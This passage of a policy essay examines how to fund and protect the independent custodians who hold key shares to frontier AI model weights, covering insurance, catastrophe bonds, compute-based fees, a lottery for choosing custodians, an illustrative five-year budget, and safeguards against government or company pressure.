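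Insurers may not want to cover even much smaller losses. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The insurer Mosaic said this is because outsiders see the technology as too much of a "black box". If the law requires insurance that nobody will sell, developers must either stop or get an exemption, and an exemption seems more likely.

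A catastrophe bond, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes for AI, is one way to raise the limit. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them interest, and if a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the investors' money goes to pay for the damage. This could bring in far more capital than insurers have for AI, and the money would be there when needed. But investors would want an expert estimate of the risk. If the developer picked and paid the expert, the developer would be in much the same position as the arranger of a mortgage security in 2005.

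Developers would also choose their insurers, and an insurer that demanded strict audits might lose business to one that didn't. Lax insurers eventually lose money when claims are frequent, as with cars. But if the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, an insurer has a 99% chance of going ten years without one. An underwriter whose bonus depends on each year's sales could do well in that time by asking few questions.

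Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that it took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers make customers reduce their risk instead of only pricing it. AI insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Compulsory insurance could help if the law also gave insurers the right to inspect their customers, but insurers would then need skilled auditors from the same small field.

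Finally, insurers care only about harm that the developer would have to pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that under current American law, a victim generally has to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established in a new field, so compulsory insurance would need to come with stricter liability. Liability policies also commonly exclude harm that the customer causes on purpose. An insurer would therefore have little reason to worry about a chief executive who copied the weights to seize power.

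Trout (2024) proposes a public programme in which developers would pay the government a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. This would stop them from shopping for a lenient insurer. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute (roughly, the computing power used, adjusted for more efficient methods), which is easy to measure and hard to dispute. But if the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one for a training run of the same size, and neither would save money by passing a strict audit.

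### Five custodians for five years

Custodians need steady pay during a dispute even more than auditors do. A custodian has to keep refusing for as long as the company keeps asking, perhaps for a year, and may also have to pay a lawyer.

A levy might work if the money were collected in advance, but not if a legislature had to approve the funding each year. Insurers that don't cover deliberate misuse have little reason to pay for custodians. Government employees would be poor custodians whenever the government wanted the model weights. The best combination is probably a prefunded trust with overseers chosen by lottery.

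Suppose a neutral body vets 20 candidates and draws five at random, each to hold one key share, with a quorum of three. The company has secretly won over three of the 20. The chance that all three are among the five is 136 in 15,504, or just under 1%. If the company picked the five itself, it could appoint all three.

Here is a possible budget for a single five-year term, using the retired judge's fee of $200,000 a year. The amounts are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that interest on the fund roughly keeps up with inflation.

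| Item | Each year | Whole term |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for five custodians | $1,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Technical experts | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Liability insurance | $250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Secure storage, staff and monthly checks of the key shares | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Managing the fund | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Running costs for a sixth year | | $1,900,000 |
| Finding two replacements | | $200,000 |
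| Legal reserve | | $3,000,000 |
| **Total** | | **$14,600,000** |

Only about a third of the money goes on the custodians' normal fees. Paying for experts lets the custodians check requests themselves. The sixth year of funding covers a dispute that begins shortly before the term ends. Without it, the company could stop arguing and wait for the money to run out. If a lawsuit cost the custodians $250,000 a month, the reserve would last a year.

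A developer large enough to fall under the strictest part of the FRONTIER Act spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on development. The fund would cost it $2.9 million a year, less than 0.1% of that. The greater burden is that the company could no longer unlock its weights without permission.

Badly chosen rules could defeat the fund's purpose. Unspent money should go towards the next term, with different custodians. If it went back to the company, the company would gain by obstructing the custodians' experts, and if the custodians kept it, they would gain by not hiring any. The fund should pay fees automatically every month, so that nobody has to approve a payment to a custodian who has just refused. The company shouldn't be able to stop the payments by accusing her of misconduct. Only a court or an arbitrator should be able to stop them, after hearing her side.

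### Whoever controls the fund

Each of these designs takes leverage from the company and gives some of it to someone else. A trustee who can delay payments can pressure the custodians. A levy board that sets auditors' rates can underpay the ones it dislikes, and an agency that runs a lottery can decide who qualifies to enter it.

The most serious version of this problem involves governments, because they have their own uses for powerful AI. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the Act would give the power to license verifiers to an Under Secretary of Commerce appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A verifier that embarrassed the administration could have trouble keeping its licence. The June draft's definition of catastrophic risk also excluded risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A verifier using that definition could overlook the possibility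 that the government would lawfully use a model to do serious harm.

Suppose a government asks an AI company to unlock a model without its guardrails for domestic surveillance, and the company agrees because it wants the contract. Only the custodians can then prevent it. If a ministry pays them, it can stop their fees immediately. Their funding would have been safer if it had come from the company and been held in a private trust. Although the company also wants them to give in, neither it nor the government could take the money back without going to court.

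Dividing control among institutions can protect the fund as it protects the weights. One body could hold the money and pay it out on fixed dates, another could run the lottery, and a court could hear complaints about misconduct. An official who wanted to punish a custodian would then need the help of at least one institution that didn't answer to him. The separation would be weaker if one person could appoint the heads of all three. A legislature could still abolish the arrangement, but it would have to do so in public, and the custodians could keep refusing while it debated.
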